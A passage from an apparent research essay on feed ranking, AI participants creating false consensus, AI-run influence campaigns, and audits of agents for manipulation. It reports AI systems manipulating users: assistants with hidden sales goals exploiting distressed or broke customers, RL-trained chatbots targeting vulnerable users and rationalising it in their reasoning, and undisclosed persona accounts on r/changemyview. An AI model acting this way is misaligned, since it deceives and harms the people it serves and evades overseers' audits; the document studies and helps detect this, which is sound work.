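The largest gap is that every one of these experiments changed the feeds of a small minority. The participants' friends kept their old feeds, and politicians, journalists and influencers had no reason to write differently. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, authors would get different rewards, and the loop might run in the other direction. Stray and colleagues expect a change to the whole platform to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. They may be right, but they could not test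 this, and an experiment on individuals cannot rule out the opposite, for instance if authors found new ways to provoke people that the ranking software did not recognise. (Such spillovers are also hard to measure when researchers do have a whole platform to work with.)

### A simulated platform that stayed divided

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) got round this limitation by building a platform where they could change everyone's feed at once. Its 500 users were language models, mostly GPT-4o-mini, each playing a character based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each timeline contained ten posts, half from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts.

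The users soon divided along party lines. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which subtracts the share of follows within a group from the share that cross between groups. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, meaning about 92% of follows were within a group. Attention was also unequal, with 10% of posts getting 90% of reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

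They then tried six changes, in more extreme versions than a company would be likely to adopt:

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show unfollowed accounts' posts in chronological order | 56 | Reposts more equal; partisan users gained influence; segregation not reduced |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on segregation or partisan influence |
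| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little effect |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Partisan users lost influence; E–I index improved to −0.74; attention slightly more unequal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting; divisions unchanged |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little effect |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come more from the basic design of social media than from its algorithms. People repost what provokes them, others discover accounts through those reposts, and the resulting network determines what everyone sees next. If so, an engagement optimiser might cause less of the harm than its critics think, and removing it would help less than they hope.

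The simulation supports a weaker version of this conclusion. Larooij and Törnberg describe their basic platform as free of recommendation algorithms and engagement optimisation, but it chose the five posts from unfollowed accounts from those with many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is the fairer test, and its users still mostly followed their own side. So engagement ranking was not necessary for segregation in this simulation, although it greatly increased the inequality of attention.

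The simulation also doesn't show that people become more extreme or more hostile without ranking. Larooij and Törnberg measured whom users followed and whose posts spread, which corresponds to only the last row of the table for the invented tax dispute. They didn't measure whether users' beliefs or feelings toward the other party changed. Their finding that no change to the feed solved the problem is therefore consistent with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that re-ranking makes real people a little less hostile.

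The simulated users probably also differ from people in how they choose whom to follow. A language model told its character's party, ideology and religion may be more consistently partisan than the survey respondent on whom the character is based. The simulated users chose from news headlines when they wrote posts, whereas entertainment accounts supplied 42% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. People who follow the same football club or comedian have a reason to connect that is unrelated to party. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but those models could share the same stereotypes. They acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real data and call their findings a starting point.

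Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) made one such check in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They gave 13,835 simulated users, also played by GPT-4o-mini, feeds of 40 real tweets. When they added news posts, engagement with news rose by about as much, relative to the extra news, as it had in an experiment with people. But the simulated users were very sensitive to position. News attracted 7.6% of their actions when two news posts were added at random places in the feed, and 40.8% when the two posts were at or near the top. No comparable human experiment was available to check that second figure. People also favour the top of a feed, partly because they stop scrolling, but the model read all 40 posts at once, so its preference must have another cause. A simulation like this may correctly predict the direction of a ranking change's effect and still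 get its size badly wrong.

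## AI participants and the appearance of agreement

A feed-ranking system selects which posts people see, but an AI participant adds its own posts and votes, which members count along with everyone else's. It can therefore influence a group without persuading anyone by argument if it changes what members think the others believe.

### Votes, repetition and tipping points

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured how a single vote affects later ratings in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). Over five months, they took about 101,000 new comments on a social news site and randomly gave some of them one upvote, some one downvote and most of them nothing. Because the planted votes were random, they did not reflect the comments' quality. Even so, the first viewer of an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untreated one, and upvoted comments ended with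 scores 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had little lasting effect, since readers who disagreed with them responded with upvotes. The herding after upvotes was clear for comments on politics, culture and business, but not for those on technology or general news.

No AI agent took part in this experiment, and the software that cast the votes did not learn. But any AI account can cast an early vote, and a learning agent would have a reason to. Suppose one policy runs ten accounts and its reward is the number of upvotes their posts receive. The accounts could raise the reward by voting for each other, so a sensible developer would exclude those votes from the count. But if an early vote from one account leads two more real people to upvote a post because they believe others like it, the reward still rises by two, and the agent still has an incentive to cast early votes.

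Repeating a claim can make it more believable even when readers know that all the posts come from one source. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand reported in 2018 that people who had seen a false news headline once later rated it as more accurate than similar headlines they had not seen. This happened even when the story was labelled as disputed by fact-checkers, though not when the claim was absurd. One exposure has a small effect, but an AI account can restate a claim all day at almost no cost.

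Norms can also change abruptly. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, members were paired and earned money if they both gave the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers planted players who always used a different one. These players made up between 15% and 35% of a group. They usually brought most of the group over to the new name if they made up at least about 25% of it, but failed below that level.

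A simple model explains why the change is so sudden. Suppose people use whichever name most of their last 12 partners used, and flip a coin after a tie. If 20% of a large group is committed to the new name, about 1% of the others will switch because they happen to meet enough committed players. These converts make the new name slightly more common, but their share levels off below 2%. If 25% is committed, the share of converts rises from 3% to 5% to 7% and so on until nearly everyone has switched. The threshold in this model is about 24%.

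The planted players followed one fixed rule and did not argue for the new name. Software is well suited to this role because it can follow the rule indefinitely, even while in the minority. Ten AI accounts in a forum with 30 regular members would make up a quarter of the group. However, the people in the experiment had no attachment to the old name and were paid to match. Someone with a settled view on abortion is in a different position, so the result gives no reason to expect political opinions to tip at 25%. It applies better to conventions such as which words a community uses, how it treats newcomers, or whether it accepts insults.

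### False consensus and independent judgement

Agreement among many people is evidence for a view because they could have disagreed. A false consensus looks like such agreement, but without the possibility of disagreement. (Psychologists use "false consensus effect" for something else, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own opinion.) A false consensus misleads readers about how many people reached a view separately, even if every post is true and the view is correct.

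Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that any one member's opinion about it is right 60% of the time. Each independent member who believes the rumour multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten such members raise the odds to 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, so the reader should be 98% confident that it is true. If one person with the same accuracy runs all ten accounts, the reader has heard only one person's opinion and should be 60% confident. If that person would have posted the same thing whether or not the rumour was true, the posts are not evidence and the reader should stay at 50%.

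Independence comes in degrees. If n judgements have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. A thousand judgements with a correlation of only 0.1 are therefore worth about ten independent ones. Real communities already fall well short of independence, since members read the same news and see each other's votes. AI accounts under common control make this worse, and so can accounts with different owners that run on the same underlying model.

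### Bots that improved a group's work

AI participants can also help people coordinate. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis tested this in *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (2017), with 4,000 people in 230 networks. Each network had 20 positions, and bots held three of them in most networks. Each participant chose a colour, and the group succeeded only when no two neighbours had the same one.

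Groups often get stuck in this game because each person can see only their neighbours, so a change that would help the whole network may look like a mistake to them. Most of the bots usually chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbours but sometimes chose at random. When bots in central positions chose at random 10% of the time, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%. The random choices disturbed arrangements that looked fine locally but were preventing a solution. They also changed how people played with other people, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

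These bots followed fixed rules and didn't learn. They helped by occasionally breaking a pattern that everyone around them had accepted, which is the opposite of producing false consensus. The experiment still supports a worry about AI accounts, because three very simple bots changed the behaviour of people they never interacted with.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) tested language models in ordinary conversation. In November 2026, 221 marketing students discussed Thanksgiving memories over four days in nine online threads. Three threads had only human members, three added "generic" AI agents, and three added agents with personas the researchers built from Reddit users' writing styles. After every two human comments, one of a thread's four agents got a chance to reply. The agents followed prompts and did not learn from the replies. The consent form told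 every student that AI agents might take part, but no label identified the agents.

| | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity between students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Felt heard (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Thought someone in the thread was AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |

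Far fewer students went unanswered, but this measure counts replies from the AI. The agents answered 67% to 71% of students. If they had chosen whom to answer at random and people had behaved as they did without AI, about 20% of students would still have had no reply. The agents' replies are therefore enough to explain the improvement. In the generic threads, students replied to each other less.

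Chakraborty and colleagues also argue that quick replies keep people in a discussion, because students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again. But about the same share of students posted a second time in all three conditions. Students who stayed longer may have been more likely both to be there when a reply arrived and to post again.

The finding about breadth is more interesting because it concerns only what the students wrote. A thread was broader when its posts were less similar in meaning. The human-only threads stayed mostly on Friendsgiving and football, while students in threads with AI also wrote about games, films and other holidays. This is some evidence that AI members need not make a conversation more uniform. However, there were only three threads per condition, and an early comment can set the direction of a whole thread.

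The agents' own writing was much less varied. In simulations based on real Reddit threads, the similarity between comments was 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for agents with personas, compared with 0.23 for people. A question from an AI agent can remind someone of another story to tell about a subject like Thanksgiving. But if the subject is divisive, several agents with similar views might make one opinion look more popular than it is, and nobody has run the experiment on such a subject.

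The persona agents also often shared personal experiences that no one had had, a problem the ratings don't capture. They used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for the generic agents. Such invented stories would be false testimony in a discussion of a medical treatment or a crime, though an invented holiday memory does little harm.

What an operator measures partly determines whether it would keep an AI participant that improves discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in simulated social media environments. AI-written summaries raised the quality of comments without systematically making them more toxic, but people engaged less. The summaries weren't trained on engagement, and an operator who kept only the AI features with the most engagement would probably have dropped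 them.

### Undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known test of AI persuasion in a real community without telling its members. On Reddit's r/changemyview, which had about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models.

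The researchers compared three kinds of comment. Generic comments used only the text of the post. For personalised comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. "Community-aligned" comments came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had already won deltas, so it had learned from the community's past approval, much as Walter learned from old Bluesky posts. The other two kinds relied on prompts. The researchers did not retrain any of the three on the deltas it won during the experiment.

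According to the researchers' draft paper, personalised comments received a delta about 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments. Personalisation added almost nothing, and the community-aligned model, the only one trained on approval, did worst of the three. This is a single result, but it suggests that imitating what a community has rewarded can be less effective than asking a strong general model to argue well.

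The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the 3% figure came from comments members wrote for many reasons, including jokes and quick objections, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI writers. Posters also give deltas as a public courtesy to people who put effort into a reply, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a month later.

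Some of the persuasion may also have come from lies about who was writing. The accounts posed as, among others, a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers had reason to treat these comments as evidence of what a member of that group had experienced or believed. A single false persona therefore works like false consensus on a small scale, because it adds the testimony of someone who doesn't exist. The draft doesn't separate the effect of these identities from the effect of the arguments.

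The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had not asked members for consent, although they told the models in one prompt that users had given it. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment by hand before posting it and that the study could not have worked if people had known.

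The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and said the committee would review such studies more strictly. It initially defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks small. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and in May 2025 the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. The results therefore exist only in a draft that no journal has reviewed, and other researchers could not repeat the experiment without committing the same wrong.

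### AI accounts that follow the crowd

AI accounts could help create a false consensus, even if nobody intended one, by going along with what others seem to be doing. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Corvinus University of Budapest studied this in a paper published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. According to *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, they gave five language models the same choices people had faced in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people judged energy policies after learning how many others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their contacts already used.

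Feng and colleagues used the answers to estimate each participant's threshold, the share of other people who must do something before the participant will do it too. The models generally had lower thresholds than people. The team then ran 155,520 simulations of how a behaviour spreads through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing some of the members with AI agents. The behaviour spread further and faster in networks with more agents, and even a fairly small share made a difference.

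In a hypothetical case, Dana has ten contacts and will switch to a new app once four of them have. Only three have, so Dana has not switched. If one of the other seven is an AI agent with a threshold of two, the agent switches, which brings Dana's count to four, and Dana switches too. That may in turn bring one of Dana's contacts to their own threshold.

The agents in the study answered structured questions and were not rewarded for spreading anything. They didn't favour a particular cause, so they would help a useful habit spread as readily as a harmful rumour. Feng and colleagues put no agents into a real community, and their simulations depend on people giving some weight to an AI account's choice. People who knew which contacts were AI might ignore them, while people who didn't know would count an agent's choice as another independent opinion when the agent had only copied the crowd.

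### Coordinated agents

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, gives the strongest warning about AI participants. Its 22 authors include Christakis and Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the tipping-point study. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, and adapt to engagement as it comes in. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

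Schroeder and colleagues say that they distinguish documented trends from projections, and the two support quite different levels of concern:

| Subject | Documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Swarms tailor messages to each community and gradually change its norms |
| Elections | Deepfakes appeared in 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Swarms suppress or mobilise voters and erode trust in courts and electoral bodies |
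| Consensus | Simple botnets repeat messages to look like many supporters | Thousands of varied personas create apparent agreement across political divides |
| Learning | Agents can have memory, planning and communication | Swarms run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions |
| Training data | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently for AI companies' web crawlers | Invented claims become fixed in future models |

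Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI agents would do harm mainly by creating false consensus. Agents would plant the same idea in separate communities and like each other's posts, and the apparent agreement would lead people to change their minds. Some of those people would then share the idea themselves. Experiments on votes and tipping points make each step plausible, but nobody has observed the whole sequence. Schroeder and colleagues describe these pathways as conditional on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

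The article also gives a good reason for doubt. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to it, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slow pace of human operators, which AI could remove. Cheaper posts alone would not solve the other problem, which was that most people never saw the operation's posts. A swarm would need to join communities where people already talk to each other, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that memory and better imitation of people would make this possible.

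The projection about learning is closest to the agents studied elsewhere in this field. A swarm's learning speed would depend on the size of its audience as well as its computing power, whether it kept its most successful messages or trained on engagement. An operator would need about 80,000 views of each message to reliably distinguish a 2.2% reply rate from a 2.0% one, but only about 1,100 views of each to distinguish 4% from 2%. A swarm with a modest following could therefore learn quickly that outraged messages get more replies than dull announcements, but it could not run millions of reliable tests of small differences in wording.

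Schroeder and colleagues argue that helpful swarms would not simply cancel out harmful ones, because honest operators can't use deception or impersonation and engagement-driven platforms often reward outrage. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, since people who learn about fake accounts may begin to doubt real ones. Students in the Thanksgiving experiment showed such doubt on a small scale. Even in the threads with no AI, 61% of those who answered the questionnaire thought that someone was an AI, though the consent form had suggested the possibility.

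Schroeder and colleagues propose leaving artificial engagement out of rankings and payments to creators. This would weaken the incentive for accounts to vote for each other, if platforms could identify those accounts, which is itself hard. They also favour stronger proof of identity, but they warn that it could expose dissidents and whistleblowers, so they suggest letting verified people post anonymously.

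*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (USC Viterbi, 2026) describes a simulation of X with 50 AI agents, ten of which were assigned to act as influence operators and coordinated without human direction. Their audience was also AI, so the study is evidence about coordination but not about persuading people. Communities made up only of AI accounts, such as Moltbook and Chirper, have the same limitation. Chakraborty and colleagues found that discussions on Moltbook were more positive, less toxic and narrower than those of people on Reddit, which is a reason not to treat one as a model of the other.

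### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to run networks of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. In the reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials describe these as among the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese open models handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating posts. Investigators attributed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to states and two Israeli ones to private companies. The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude.

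The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and had nearly 80,000 followers. This is probably the operation in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), which reported in August that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the operation's meme pages on Instagram. The operators also messaged politicians and news outlets to propose working together, but none agreed. People follow meme pages because they are funny, so the follower count shows that the campaign found an audience but not that it changed anyone's opinion.

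IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, disputes the description of its work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), its accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents' attempts to boost engagement had not been very successful. A company accused of manipulation has a reason to play down its success, but posting on both sides fits a test better than an attempt to help one candidate.

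Other operations have tried to create false consensus using AI less autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers misuse that the company had stopped since December 2025. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that Anthropic had described nine cases in which groups from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to amplify the same political view.

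Many attempts to fake agreement fail because they don't find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a covert network in which most posts and accounts got little or no engagement. In some of the exchanges that OpenAI published, all the reactions came from the network's own accounts, so the apparent agreement could have misled hardly anyone. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* gives a reason not to assume that AI agents have taken over such work. The company, which sells services in this area, found that posting by covert Russian and Chinese accounts on X fell by about half from 2024 to 2026, while the number of accounts did not grow much. Their operators mostly reused old accounts and were not widely using AI agents to create new ones.

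It is unclear whether any of the agents in the 2026 campaigns learned from engagement. Meta wrote that AI is now part of systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". But an agent can adapt simply by following an instruction to write about whatever is trending, and none of the public reports describes agents trained on likes or replies, or operators who kept the accounts that did best. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that AI agents can run fake accounts at scale, which is one part of the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. There is much less evidence that such accounts change minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

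## Testing an agent for manipulation

An agent's posts alone rarely show whether it has learned to manipulate people. Someone with access to the agent can find out much more. A developer can inspect the training set-up, retrain the agent under different conditions and run it on thousands of invented users, and an outside auditor can do at least some of this.

### Checking for an incentive

The check that takes the least work can be done without users. An auditor draws a causal influence diagram of the training set-up and looks for a path from the agent's actions, through something about people, to its reward. The auditor has to know the reward formula, how far ahead the agent counts reward, what it remembers about each user and how the developer decides which version to release.

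Language models need a further check, because a business that deploys one can write a goal into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Inspecting the model's training would not reveal that goal.

An agent has no incentive to manipulate if the path is missing, but finding the path shows only that manipulation may be worth learning. Nearly every agent rewarded for later engagement will have such a path, so the check is more useful for choosing which agents to test further than for identifying those that manipulate.

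### Training a second agent that cannot change anyone

A stronger test compares the agent with one that never had anything to gain by changing people. It follows from Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of exploiting user tampering, and a developer could run it like this:

1. Build a simulator in which the agent's posts can change users' hidden preferences.
2. Train the agent in it several times, with different random starting points.
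3. Copy the simulator, but stop posts from changing preferences. Leave everything else alone, including changes that users would go through anyway.
4. Train the same kind of agent in the copy, again several times.
5. Give both sets of agents the same users with the same histories, and compare their choices. A difference counts only if it is larger than the differences between runs within each set.
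6. Run both sets in the original simulator, and measure how much they change users and how much reward they earn.

In the 30-post example, the first agent would open with five opposing posts and the second would show none. In the original simulator, the first agent would earn about 19.2 clicks and the second 9. In the copy, the second would still earn 9, but the first would earn only 8 because the opposing posts would no longer gain it anything. Over half of the first agent's reward in the original simulator would therefore come from having changed the user.

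Comparing the two agents also accounts for the posts a recommender has to try while learning what a new user likes. The user may dislike some of these posts, so showing them can look like an attempt to polarise the user. The second agent also has to learn what its users like, so any extra opposing posts from the first need another explanation. Users whom no post can change, like Kasirzadeh and Evans' centrist, provide a check on the test itself, because both agents should treat such a user alike once they have identified them.

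The test's reliability depends on how accurately the simulator models people. In the 30-post example, showing an opposing post benefits the agent only if it raises the later chance of a click by more than about 2.3%. If the true figure is 5% but the simulator uses 1%, both agents will behave identically, and a design that would polarise real people will pass the test. The opposite mistake produces a false alarm. A simulator also contains only the weaknesses its designers thought of, so one that models political opinions but not loneliness can't expose an agent that exploits loneliness. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest adding more varied sources, longer episodes and users whose preferences also shift for outside reasons. Even with these changes, the test measures what a training method tends to produce, and the deployed agent may have learned something different from its interactions with real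 people.

Developers could adapt the test to language models. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users who took a risk gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the dangers. A developer could train a second model with users whose decisions were fixed before the conversation. This model could not raise its ratings by persuading users to take the risk, so any difference in how often the two models mentioned the dangers could help show whether the first left them out to influence users' decisions.

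### Why a random audit can miss targeting

Reading a sample of conversations from an agent already in use is a poor test for manipulation if the agent misbehaves with only a few people, as the chatbot did when 2% of its users rewarded harmful encouragement.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the agent misbehaves in 80% of its conversations with them and in none of the others. It then misbehaves in 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%, of all conversations. The chance of finding no misbehaviour is 0.984ⁿ in n randomly chosen conversations and 0.2ⁿ in n conversations with vulnerable users.

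| Conversations read | Chance of finding nothing, random users | Chance of finding nothing, vulnerable users only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 20% | Practically zero |
| 300 | 0.8% | Practically zero |

Three conversations with people the agent targets are thus as informative as 300 with random people. Even if a random audit of 100 conversations finds one or two bad replies, the auditor will probably conclude that the agent makes occasional mistakes. The auditor can detect the targeting only by checking who received those replies.

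Imperfect reviewers make the problem worse. In 10,000 random conversations, a reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would catch 128 of the 160 harmful ones and raise 492 false alarms. In 200 conversations with only vulnerable users, the same reviewer would also catch 128 harmful ones but raise only two false alarms.

### The same request from different people

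An auditor can test an agent on invented vulnerable users instead of waiting for real ones. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as company chat assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first asked each model to choose between two options 20 times, and kept the situation only if the model clearly preferred one. They then gave the assistant a hidden goal of selling the other option. One assistant had recommended a $420 refund over a $150 airline voucher every time. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher to a customer who was short of money and gave that as the reason.

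Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." The other pairs concerned distress, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to. Two language models judged whether each of the 619,600 replies used the customer's situation as leverage. The measure of targeting was

(rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (the same difference, other customers)

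If a goal raised the rate from 1% to 16% for customers short of money and from 1% to 6% for the others, targeting would be 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. The subtraction matters because an assistant can also exploit a customer's statement that they have plenty of money, for example by telling them that the upgrade is easily affordable.

When given a plainly stated goal, the nine open models pushed the option in 54.1% of replies that they had originally rejected, up from 13.9% without a goal. Exploitation rose by 6.7 points when the customer was distressed and by 10.4 when the customer was short of money. When the prompt offered the assistant 100 points for success and asked it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared, these increases grew to 11.6 and 15.8. Fourteen of the 15 models pursued the goal, and 12 of them exploited distress or money trouble. GPT-6.1-sol hardly pursued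 the goal. GPT-5.4-mini pursued it fairly often but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't.

These assistants received their goal in an instruction rather than learning it from customers' reactions, so the experiment shows only that many models will readily exploit a weakness when given a reason to. The same design would suit an agent trained on engagement, which could be compared with its version from before that training instead of a version without a goal. The situations were artificial, though, and each conversation was one message and one reply. The two judges also agreed much less about whether a reply exploited a weakness than about whether it pushed the goal.

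A good result in one such test may not carry over to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models' rankings on manipulation changed from task to task. It also found no effect from telling models about performance incentives in the prompt. This seems to conflict with the effect of offering 100 points in Jiang and colleagues' test, but their prompt also asked the assistant to think about the customer's wants and fears, which may have mattered more than the points.

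### Finding the vulnerable group

Jiang and colleagues had to choose the four vulnerabilities in advance, and two were poor guesses. Models exploited customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than they exploited knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Overlooking a trait that a model does exploit is more dangerous than testing one that it doesn't. One of Williams and colleagues' models learned to target users who liked red, a group that no theory of vulnerability would have led an auditor to test.

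Software that detects exploitation has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on three of four types of vulnerability and tested them on the fourth. These detectors scored 73, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while detectors trained on the same number of examples covering all four types scored 84. Even the detectors trained on all four missed more exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to others, possibly because comforting and manipulative sentences use many of the same words.

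A developer can search for the group by starting with conversations with the users whose ratings of the agent rose most during training. If the agent targets people because they reward it, their ratings should have risen. An auditor can also vary hundreds of details in otherwise identical profiles and see which ones change the agent's advice. If 200 details make no real difference, about ten will appear to matter at the usual 5% threshold, so any that appear to matter need a second test on fresh conversations. Varying the profiles won't be enough if the agent works out who is vulnerable during the conversation, so the simulated users must also behave differently from one another.

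The auditor doesn't have to identify the vulnerable group very accurately. To have a 95% chance of catching the agent with a 1.6% overall rate, an auditor needs 186 random conversations. If only a tenth of the people in the suspected group are actually vulnerable, the rate within that group is still 8%, and 36 conversations from that group are enough.

Searching real users' records intrudes on their privacy. To compare lonely users with others, somebody has to record who is lonely, and a company or an agent could use the same record to target them. Testing with invented profiles avoids this but can miss weaknesses the agent found in real people. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to run an auditor's tests on its own records and release only totals, though the auditor then has to trust the developer to run them properly. Auditors could also use conversations that users choose to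 share, but the people most dependent on an agent may be the least likely to share theirs.

### Longer conversations

Some manipulation takes time, because an agent may need to win someone's trust or learn what worries them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios of four exchanges each. In each scenario, the model received a hidden objective and GPT-4o played a user with a particular personality and weaknesses. GPT-4o also scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency and encouraging dependence, for a maximum total of 150.

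The four models with average totals above 30 were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored lower although its general ability was similar, so a capable model is not necessarily manipulative. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies. The models never denied plain facts in 13,000 dialogues, which suggests that a test for outright lies would have missed most of what the judge considered manipulative.

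Users also tended to resist less in dialogues with higher manipulation scores, with a correlation of −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario. This is weak evidence about people, because the user was a language model too.

Four exchanges are also far fewer than an AI account might have with a forum member over a year. A tester could fill the agent's memory with months of invented conversations with a user, then ask the agent for advice on the same question as on the first day. If the new advice is worse for the user but earns the agent more reward, the agent may be exploiting what it has learned about that person.

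### Comparing versions as reward rises

Tests on the finished agent can't show whether training caused its behaviour, since the model may have flattered users from the start. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. They can run every checkpoint with the same test users and plot harmful behaviour against reward.

Reward that keeps rising while users stop benefiting or become worse off suggests manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour became more extreme as training continued. For their before-and-after comparisons, they used the checkpoint with the highest reward because a developer would normally pick that one. Choosing a checkpoint this way can therefore select one of the most harmful versions.

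A developer who tracks only one type of harm may be misled. Williams and colleagues' filtered booking assistant talked people out of travelling instead of lying to them. A developer would have seen an improvement by counting only lies, but not by counting the users who got the booking they wanted.

Small samples are another problem, particularly for rare harms. A developer needs about 2,300 conversations from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate of harm from a 1% rate. Concentrating on users who are likely to be vulnerable reduces that number, for the same reason that it helps an audit.

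### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers can search it for signs of manipulation. This method is limited because the reasoning can justify harmful advice as good for the user, as it did in Williams and colleagues' chatbot. The researchers compared the chatbot's reasoning about copies of the same user with different personality traits. It quite often showed a willingness to deceive the gullible copy for that user's own benefit, and it very rarely led to better advice.

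The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Training had rewarded the harmful replies, and the model's reasoning came to justify them. This happened even though the model wrote out no reasoning during training, so leaving reasoning out of the reward does not guarantee that the reasoning stays honest.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses whether the model's reasoning is readable. It rates 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. It also states that, apart from a length penalty and minor exceptions, rewards did not depend on the reasoning. These precautions are useful, but readable reasoning can still be a self-serving justification.

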